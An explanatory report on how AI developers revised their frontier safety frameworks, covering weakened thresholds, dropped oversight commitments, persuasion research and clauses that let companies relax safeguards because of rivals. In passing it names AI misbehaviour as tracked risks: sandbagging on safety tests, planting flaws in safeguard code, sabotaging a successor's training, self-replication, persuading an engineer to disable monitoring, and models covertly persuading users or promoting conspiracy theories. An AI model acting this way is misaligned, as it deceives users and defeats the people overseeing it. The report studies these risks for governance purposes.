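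A footnote in version 2 reduces testing further. It covers models that OpenAI makes from an existing model by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further on selected data) or quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power to run). If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". This makes sense for quantising, because a compressed copy is rarely more capable than the original. But fine-tuning is often meant to make a model better at something, and a small improvement could take a model just below High over the threshold. OpenAI makes an exception if it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly, but the obvious way to find out is to test the model. Zhu found no mention of this footnote among the twelve items in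 OpenAI's changelog.

### Outsiders and the board

OpenAI promised in the beta that independent third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards, as often as its safety advisory group specified. It also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In version 2, third parties test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI thinks a release "warrants deeper testing", and they test its safeguards on similar terms. The safety advisory group "may opt" to ask for independent experts' opinions. OpenAI can still use as many outside testers as before, but releasing a model without any would no longer break a promise. Zhu points out that OpenAI did not list this change in its changelog.

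The board's position also weakened. Under the beta, staff sent the leadership and the board a monthly report on risks, unless either changed the schedule, and the board was to receive documents "without needing to proactively ask". Version 2 has no monthly report. The board's safety committee can still demand information and reverse decisions, but it may have to know what to ask for. OpenAI also dropped its commitment to consult the board when appointing the safety advisory group. It did announce that it was giving less priority to safety drills, which the beta had recommended at least once a year, because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously.

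OpenAI tightened its rules in three places besides cybersecurity. First, it introduced the Safeguards Reports. Second, before using a model with High cyber capability on a large scale inside the company, it must also protect against the model acting against its developers' wishes. The beta's deployment rule covered only external release. Third, for major releases, OpenAI now promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. Still, most of the revision was loosening. Zhu found that OpenAI had materially changed 32 existing commitments, strengthening only two of them, and had added ten new ones.

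### Google DeepMind's vaguer thresholds

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its two cybersecurity thresholds, as well as from its AI research threshold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model crossed the cybersecurity threshold if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more", so that an attack costing $1 million would cost $100,000 or less. Under the next version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model must provide "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" to cross it. To apply this, the company has to estimate how many more attacks would happen and how much damage they would do, which is much harder for an outsider to reproduce than a comparison of costs.

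Google DeepMind also removed its other cybersecurity threshold, which covered models that could drastically reduce the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, for example by automating the whole attack. In the company's explanation, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say Google DeepMind "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and that it also applies safeguards to models below the thresholds. It may be right to concentrate on the worst threats, but a reader who saw only the word "sharpened" would probably expect more precise definitions.

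Google DeepMind also dropped a sentence about pausing. In version 2.0, the company wrote that if the available safeguards were not enough, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Neither of the two later versions includes this sentence, though the word "may" meant that it had never obliged the company to pause. Google DeepMind still requires an internal body to approve a safety case before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold. A safety case is a reviewable argument that the developer has reduced a model's risks enough. For continued development, Google DeepMind requires security that meets its recommended level or that it "otherwise" considers adequate.

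### Who approves Google DeepMind's models

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Version 3.0 referred instead to governance bodies without naming them.

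This loosened the framework less than it might seem, because the councils were only examples, joined by "and/or", and the company could always have used another body. The firmer promise was that the AGI Safety Council would "periodically review the implementation of the Framework". In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promises instead to assess its own compliance at least once a year and have "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the assessment, but outsiders don't know which bodies those are.

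Google (2026) does name two bodies in a separate update on AI responsibility. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Outsiders can therefore learn who decides, but the company could give the decision to someone else without revising its safety framework.

Google DeepMind also loosened its rule on updating safety cases after release. It used to promise to update them as it tested its safeguards by attacking them and learned more about the threats. Since September 2025 it "may" do so if monitoring shows a need. If hackers find a new kind of jailbreak a month after a launch, the company can fix it without revisiting the safety case for that release. If it does materially change a safety case, it must submit it for internal review, which version 2.0 did not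 require.

Version 3.0 was stricter about which releases need approval. Previously, a safety case had to pass review before "general availability", which excludes limited releases. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to external deployments in general. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, it also covers large-scale use inside Google, because such a model could do harm without being released, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Google DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Zhu counted 17 commitments that Google DeepMind weakened, removed or relocated in version 3.0 and seven that it strengthened.

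### Google DeepMind's stricter revision in 2026

Zhu found a different balance in version 3.1, published seven months later, in which Google DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments, weakened six and added eleven. This version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", lower thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". If a model reaches one, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but it doesn't have to write a safety case.

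The first of these thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other concerns models with enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had called its whole section on that danger "illustrative only" and attached no conditions to it. Now it promises periodic risk assessments for such models. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind has set no lower threshold for cybersecurity to replace the one it removed in September.

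Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, and may include background checks and dedicated insider-threat teams. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had narrowed the kinds of insider that its ASL-3 security had to stop.

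In a smaller edit, Google DeepMind tightened the conditions for continuing with a model by removing the words "for example" in version 3.1. Version 3.0 had said that a model above a threshold posed an acceptable risk "if, for example," it met certain conditions, which allowed the company to accept the risk on other grounds.

Four other changes in version 3.1 made the framework looser:

- Google DeepMind used to promise to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises to review it.
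- It can skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal body would accept the risk even from a model above the threshold.
- A new version of a model with a material increase in performance used to need another risk assessment. Now it needs a full assessment only if Google DeepMind also believes that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
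- If a model sets off an early warning but the company judges it to be far from the real threshold, the company may move the warning level.

The last change is reasonable if the warning level was so low that harmless models reached it. But Google DeepMind does not have to pause training while it makes the change, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

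The change from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal use is harder to judge. Version 3.1 requires approval before a small team uses a model above the AI research threshold to build Google's security systems, a use the old wording might not have covered. But it may no longer require approval before thousands of employees use the same model for routine work.

One outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the update improved the framework, especially through the new thresholds and the higher security level. It calls the new governance section "thin". That section is a single paragraph that describes the company's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" without naming anyone.

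### Meta's rule on release

Meta's best-known change in April 2026 was to its rule for models at the "high" threshold, which give significant help towards a catastrophic outcome. Meta changed the rule from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and recorded this in its changelog.

The difference is smaller than the labels suggest. Zhu's extract from the old framework shows that Meta was also supposed to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", and it could presumably have released the model after that. Under the new version, Meta will not release a model that crosses the threshold "unless we have strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. This standard of proof is more exact than the one in the old extract. Still, Meta's stated response has changed from withholding the model to releasing it once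 Meta is satisfied with its own evidence. Zhu classes the change as moving in both directions, and so counts it as a weakening.

Elsewhere in the revision, Meta added far more than it removed. Zhu counted 57 new commitments, more than in any other revision in the study, along with 13 strengthened and 11 weakened. Zhu counts commitments worded anywhere from "must" down to "may", so some of the 57 bind Meta less than others.

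### Files that changed under the same version number

Meta had already changed its framework once, without giving it a new version number. It published version 1.1 on 3 February 2025, and by 28 March it had replaced that file with another, also called version 1.1, that covered fewer models.

Meta's original February framework covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. In the March version, Meta deleted the words "match or" and "most advanced". Zhu reads this as excluding models that only equal the best on the market. Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model from significant help towards a catastrophic outcome to help towards a "threat scenario". Zhu considers both changes material.

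This matters more than the size of the edits suggests, because two people could each have quoted "version 1.1" correctly and still disagreed about whether Meta's framework applied to a particular model. They could have settled it only by comparing the files.

Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced in this way, and only Meta's had material changes. Most of the others had trivial corrections, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname at Google DeepMind. When Google DeepMind corrected a link in March 2025, it added a page noting the correction. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", an abbreviation for a government AI institute, from a list of organisations involved in choosing the topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu does not count this edit as material, because it did not change what xAI promised to do.

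### xAI's changes without a changelog

xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, and never published an account of what it had changed. Any reader who wanted to know had to put the versions side by side.

xAI's first draft stood out for its commitment to have outsiders attack the company's safeguards. Six months later, in August 2025, xAI replaced this with a weaker commitment that, according to Zhu, changed who does the testing. xAI could still invite outsiders, but it no longer had to. A company's own staff know its safeguards better than outsiders do and can test them more often, but they work for the people who want to release the model and may share the blind spots of the colleagues who designed the safeguards.

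In June 2026 xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. Until then, xAI would deploy only a system that was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. It had also planned to add limits based on other tests. It replaced the limit with a general procedure for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, with "a margin of security".

The old limit was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. The new wording applies to every risk that xAI identifies, and xAI could use it to set a much stricter standard. But the new wording gives no number, so an outsider can no longer run the test and show that a model has failed.

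xAI's December 2025 revision, which also renamed the framework, strengthened three commitments and weakened one. Across the two larger revisions, in August 2025 and June 2026, however, Zhu counted 41 commitments weakened or removed and 20 strengthened. The lack of a changelog made changes in both directions harder to see.

### Microsoft and Naver

Microsoft and Naver loosened rules about timing. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but since February 2026 it has done so "at least every twelve months". It wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", and did not say there that the interval had doubled. Naver aimed in 2024 to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this schedule with assessments before and after launch, and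 announced that it would switch from a single measure of performance to separate criteria for context, use and impact. A system that Naver has built but not launched could now go more than three months without a check, though the new approach may suit a company whose products carry very different risks. By Zhu's count, Microsoft weakened nine existing commitments in its revision and strengthened four, while Naver weakened eleven and strengthened four.

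## Which dangers did developers stop tracking?

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and moved nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and two kinds of autonomy to a research-only list. Anthropic dropped its list of dangers under investigation in February 2026. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Most of the debate has been about persuasion, and later experiments partly support both sides. AI models now out-persuade expert humans in conversation, but there is little evidence that they shift opinion much in ordinary use.

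### What OpenAI must do about a danger it tracks

If OpenAI tracks a danger, it must work out how the model's ability could lead to severe harm, test each new frontier model for that ability before release, and apply its rules on High and Critical models to the results. Version 2 of its framework added a list with weaker commitments, called Research Categories. For the dangers on this list, OpenAI promises to study how the harm might come about, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It sets no thresholds for them, so no test score automatically requires it to hold a model back. A usage policy offers less protection before release, because it only restricts what customers may do with a model and OpenAI can't enforce it until they have the model.

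The table shows what happened to the dangers that OpenAI tracked in its 2023 beta.

| Danger in the beta | Status since April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only |
| Autonomy: improving AI | Tracked, as "AI Self-improvement" |
| Autonomy: carrying out long tasks without human direction | Research only |
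| Autonomy: surviving and copying itself | Research only |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI also added two dangers to the research list that had no category of their own in the beta. One is "sandbagging", where a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. The other is a model undermining the safeguards placed on it, for example by planting flaws in their code.

### Nuclear weapons and autonomy

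OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable and severe (thousands of deaths or comparable harm). It must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to repair it.

The danger from nuclear weapons is clearly severe enough. OpenAI says it moved them because much of the necessary expertise is classified, so it cannot fully study the danger by itself, and because a would-be bomb-maker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. These are fair points, but the first is only about how hard the danger is to measure, and the danger could still be large.

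OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons, and tests whether they do. But it dropped the beta framework's rule on release, which would have applied to a model that enabled someone with basic training to build a radiological weapon. Its listed response to such a model is now to "heighten safeguards (and consider further actions)" in consultation with the US government.

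The change on self-replication was larger, because under the beta this ability was enough to stop a model's development. OpenAI's listed response is now to make self-replication a tracked category. OpenAI would then have to write the thresholds and safeguards, possibly with the model already running.

OpenAI said its account of how autonomy could cause harm was not yet mature enough for tracking. It separated self-improvement from autonomy because self-improvement could make AI progress too fast for anyone to follow and needs different tests. These reasons make sense, and version 2 still covers long-range autonomy in some cases. If a model can work alone for long periods and also has High capability in an area such as cyberattack, the listed response is a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm.

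### Anthropic's list of possible dangers

Anthropic used to promise to maintain a list, similar to OpenAI's research list, of capabilities that "may require stronger safeguards than ASL-2 provides" but for which it could not yet define a threshold. The list included cyber operations. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, ten months after OpenAI created its own list. Zhu found no mention of the removal in Anthropic's account of the revision.

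The promise was not very demanding, since it required investigation but no particular safeguards. But it told outsiders what Anthropic was worried about before the company had decided what to do, when their advice would be most useful. Anthropic can still raise a new danger in a Risk Report. OpenAI, by contrast, announced in its changelog that it had removed persuasion and moved nuclear risks, so readers could at least object.

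### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as technical standards for showing where content came from.

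OpenAI added that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of the five criteria it failed. The most likely are severity and irremediability. A propaganda campaign rarely kills thousands of people directly, and the people it persuades can change their minds again, although an election is harder to undo.

The timing looked bad because OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out. In the beta framework, "medium" meant roughly as persuasive as ordinary human writing. The next grade, "high", meant as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country, and would have blocked a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

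*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply motivated by revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other think tanks, said OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk less priority just as their models approach it.

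One safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision anonymously. They thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and said persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a chemical attack.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold five months later for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company still accepted that persuasion can be catastrophic, but only in the worst cases. Anthropic's compliance document also has tiers for manipulation, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

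### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence for the critics comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

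The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did. The AI models beat them by 4.6 points and beat professional canvassers by 5.9. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

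The AI seems to have won because it could write more text in less time. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed and made its messages as short as the debaters', its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were wrong.

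In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

But the effects had faded by the time the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

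These results show that AI models have become better at persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking. A model that beats champion debaters is well past "medium", and OpenAI would have had to consider whether it was "high" if it still tracked persuasion. The results also show that researchers can measure this ability, although the ones who did so here worked at universities and a British government institute. The study included OpenAI's models, so the public still learned how persuasive they were, but OpenAI was not required to disclose this.

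### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A persuasive model can do little harm on a topic nobody discusses with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people over eight weeks in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

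The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The covert chatbot could argue its case only when the topic came up, and most people presumably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

This supports OpenAI's decision in two ways. It suggests that the harm from mass persuasion is far below the level of thousands of deaths. It also supports the anonymous researcher's point about testing. OpenAI cannot run an eight-week field experiment before each new model, and any test quick enough to run before release will look like the open conversation, which would greatly overstate what happens in ordinary use.

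Even so, a 1-point effect could matter in a close vote if most voters used the same chatbot and the effect carried over to how they voted. In that case the persuader would be the company that runs the chatbot, or someone who had tampered with it, so a policy on what customers may do wouldn't help much.

Real-world evidence so far fits the smaller number. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very few. One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more. That works out to 170 to 340 long conversations per 100,000 people texted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted, but many other things could explain that.

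The cost of reaching people further limits the advantage of AI persuasion, which is cheaper than traditional methods but hardly a new kind of threat. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, with this cost included, AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

### Can rules on model behaviour replace tracking?

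OpenAI's alternative to tracking depends partly on its models refusing to manipulate people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories in conversations with Americans who were unsure about them (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Most did, and belief in the theories rose substantially. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading the theories, and later corrections reversed the rise in belief.

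So rules on behaviour can work, at least for one OpenAI model in one kind of test, and the harm in this case was remediable. But it took outside researchers to show that the refusals held. If a later model refused less often, the Preparedness Framework would not require OpenAI to find out before release.

On this evidence, OpenAI was probably right to drop the old release rule for persuasion. The rule might have kept highly persuasive models off the market because of a danger that has so far been small. OpenAI had weaker grounds for also leaving persuasion off the research list, which is for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Persuasion seems to fit that description. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but the framework does not commit it to doing so.

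None of these experiments tested a model that tries to influence one well-placed person, such as an engineer who can switch off its monitoring. Such a model would not need to reach millions of voters, and a single conversation might be enough. OpenAI's framework still covers a small part of this danger, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks", meaning tricking people into giving access or information. But long-range autonomy is on the research list.

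## When may a developer relax its safeguards because of a rival?

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI meets four conditions. Anthropic had a similar exception from October 2024. Since February 2026, its commitments have instead been weaker from the outset, and it promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful too. Google DeepMind and Meta have also made allowances for what rivals do, but in vaguer terms. The argument for these clauses is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, but it fails for accidents, because each careless developer adds to the danger.

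The GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took rivals' models into account, openly or by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The table compares the main clauses. "None" means that the clause itself sets no such requirement.

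| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Required disclosure | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Its case for acting, as far as possible | None |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Anthropic | The overall risk from AI, including its own models | None |
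| Meta 1.1 (February 2025) | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Nobody named | None | None |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group | The change, and evidence that OpenAI is still stricter | Stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | Nobody named | None | None |
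| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | No duty to delay unless Anthropic leads or all close rivals are careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | Comparison with rivals, if it helps justify going ahead at high risk | ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons |

Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks in April 2026, so the table shows their 2025 wording.

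### What marginal risk measures

Competitor clauses are based on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk without it. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without a model and 1.2% with it, the model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points and the absolute risk is 1.2%.

The answer depends heavily on what a developer compares its model with, which could be human experts, the AI models available in 2023, its own previous model or a rival's current one. A model that counts as dangerous compared with those of 2023 will still count as dangerous whatever other companies release. If the developer compares it with rivals' current models instead, it can become acceptable as soon as another company releases a more dangerous one.

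Williams and colleagues think that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, but a comparison can be informative. Other industries make such comparisons too. One principle of European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In biosecurity, one more laboratory working on a virus that many laboratories already hold adds fairly little risk, although those laboratories are strictly supervised.

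A competitor clause is unusual because it lets a careful company lower its safeguards towards those of a careless rival. The transport principle, by contrast, requires newcomers to match the best existing systems. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### The clauses before OpenAI's

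Anthropic had a clause like this before OpenAI did. Its 2023 policy made an exception only for emergencies, but version 2.0, released in October 2024, added a much broader one in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

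An ordinary commercial rival could now trigger the exception, and a forecast about that rival was enough. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But unlike the 2023 text, the footnote didn't require Anthropic to consult any government first. It also set no minimum level of safeguards, so Anthropic could have matched the rival's safeguards or gone below them.

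Google DeepMind's first framework had no competitor clause. The company added one in February 2025, two months before OpenAI did, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This was looser than anything OpenAI later wrote, because it set no threshold for a rival to cross and no condition for Google DeepMind to meet. The company removed the sentence in September 2025 and kept a narrower provision about security.

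### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's 2023 beta had no competitor clause. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in a tracked category if another developer has built or released a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. It must:

- "rigorously confirm" that this has happened
- judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
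- publicly acknowledge that it is making the change
- keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to validate this

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest in any of the clauses, and the requirement to confirm the facts may be the hardest to meet. OpenAI would have to know what the rival's model can do, and developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 while still unsure whether the model needed them. OpenAI would also have to know how well the rival's safeguards work, but companies keep some of these secret, and an outsider who tests the finished model may not notice them all. If OpenAI read the condition strictly, it could rarely use the clause. But Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks explains how a company would make these assessments,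 and a company under commercial pressure may be too quick to judge a rival's safeguards inadequate.

OpenAI also doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk. This matters because the last condition only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's, and almost any safeguards would meet it if the rival had none.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its considerations include "the baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect models that have crossed the same thresholds. If a rival's model already helped novices make a pathogen, the group could conclude that a fairly weak filter on OpenAI's model is sufficient because the model adds little to the existing danger. OpenAI would not have lowered its requirements, so it would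 not have to announce an adjustment or show that it was stricter than the rival. However, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal the comparison.

### When rivals help decide whether a model is dangerous

Google DeepMind's clause in version 3.0 concerned security against theft. The company could adjust its recommended security level if, for example, its model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. This is a good argument when the public model has open weights, because a thief could download that model instead and would gain little from the theft. The argument is weaker when the public model is available only through a website, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards more easily than a customer of the website can.

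Google DeepMind also wrote that its security recommendations would be effective only if the whole field applied them, and "of limited social utility if not". That reasoning could be used to justify ignoring the recommendations if other developers did, though Google DeepMind did not say it would do so.

Meta built the comparison with rivals into its "critical" threshold. A model met the threshold only if a given attack "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival had already released a model that made the attack possible, Meta's model would not be critical, however capable it was. Meta's promise to stop development would then not apply, so it would not have to relax any safeguards.

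This test gives a strange result when two companies release equally capable models in the same week. Suppose either model could guide a terrorist through an attack that was impossible the week before. Each company can truthfully say that the attack could have happened without its own model, so neither model is critical under the test.

Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet in some jurisdictions all five owners would be liable. Williams and colleagues warn that AI companies might face similar claims, and that a company that recognises a danger and later weakens its safeguards would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

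Microsoft and Amazon made milder comparisons. In 2025 Microsoft considered how much a model added beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compared its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include rivals' models.

OpenAI based its criteria for tracking a danger partly on Meta's framework. One criterion is that the danger must be "net new" compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's latest model can't stop it from counting as new. Meta's framework let rivals affect whether the company needed safeguards at all, but OpenAI's lets them affect only which ones it needs.

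### Anthropic's conditional promises

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the situations in which the company must still try to raise its safeguards or delay.

If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. For example, if it is six months ahead but needs nine months to finish its safeguards, the duty may end before they are ready.

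Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It then has to match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Williams and Freund welcome this last promise because it could lead developers to compete on safety.

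Anthropic's duty to delay doesn't cover cases where it isn't in the lead and only some of its competitors are careful. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and that one rival has excellent safeguards and the other has almost none. The second rival alone would be enough to release Anthropic from the duty, however many careful rivals there were.

Anthropic also treats uncertainty about rivals differently than OpenAI does. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead or has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds and will have to use its best judgement. Since developers keep so much about their models secret, this difference could matter more than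 the wording of the promises.

Conditional promises can still do some good. A rival that shows Anthropic its safeguards can help bind Anthropic to similar ones, which gives the rival a reason to be open about them. Anthropic hopes such promises will prevent an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners only because each wrongly believes the others are doing so. But one developer has to go first, because if all of them started with weak safeguards and promised to be careful once the others were, they could all wait indefinitely.

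Anthropic can also use marginal risk in its Risk Reports. If it finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of absolute risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

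Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is limited. No other developer's clause requires it to explain as much. But Anthropic still has an incentive to find that its own share of the risk is small. Williams and Freund saw the same incentive in the old footnote, and it is one of their reasons for preferring the new policy to one in which Anthropic kept its pause commitment and then used the exception.

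### When total risk stays the same and when it adds up

In an example with invented numbers, a rival's model without safeguards would by itself carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and a careful developer's model would carry a 0.1% risk. The developer then relaxes its safeguards, and the risk from its model rises to 0.8%, still below the rival's.

Suppose the only danger is misuse, and everyone planning an attack uses the model with the weakest safeguards, which is the rival's. The developer's stricter safeguards then cost money without protecting anyone. If the developer relaxes them, attackers keep using the rival's model and the total risk stays at about 1%.

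Now suppose the danger is that either model might cause a catastrophe by accident, independently of the other. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

- before the change, 1 − (0.99 × 0.999), or about 1.1%
- after the change, 1 − (0.99 × 0.992), or about 1.8%

The total risk has risen by more than 60%, although the developer is still safer than its rival. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe rises from about 10% to about 17%. The developer would meet OpenAI's condition about staying more protective than the rival. Meeting the condition about overall risk would depend on whether the developer considered an extra 0.7 percentage points a year "meaningful".

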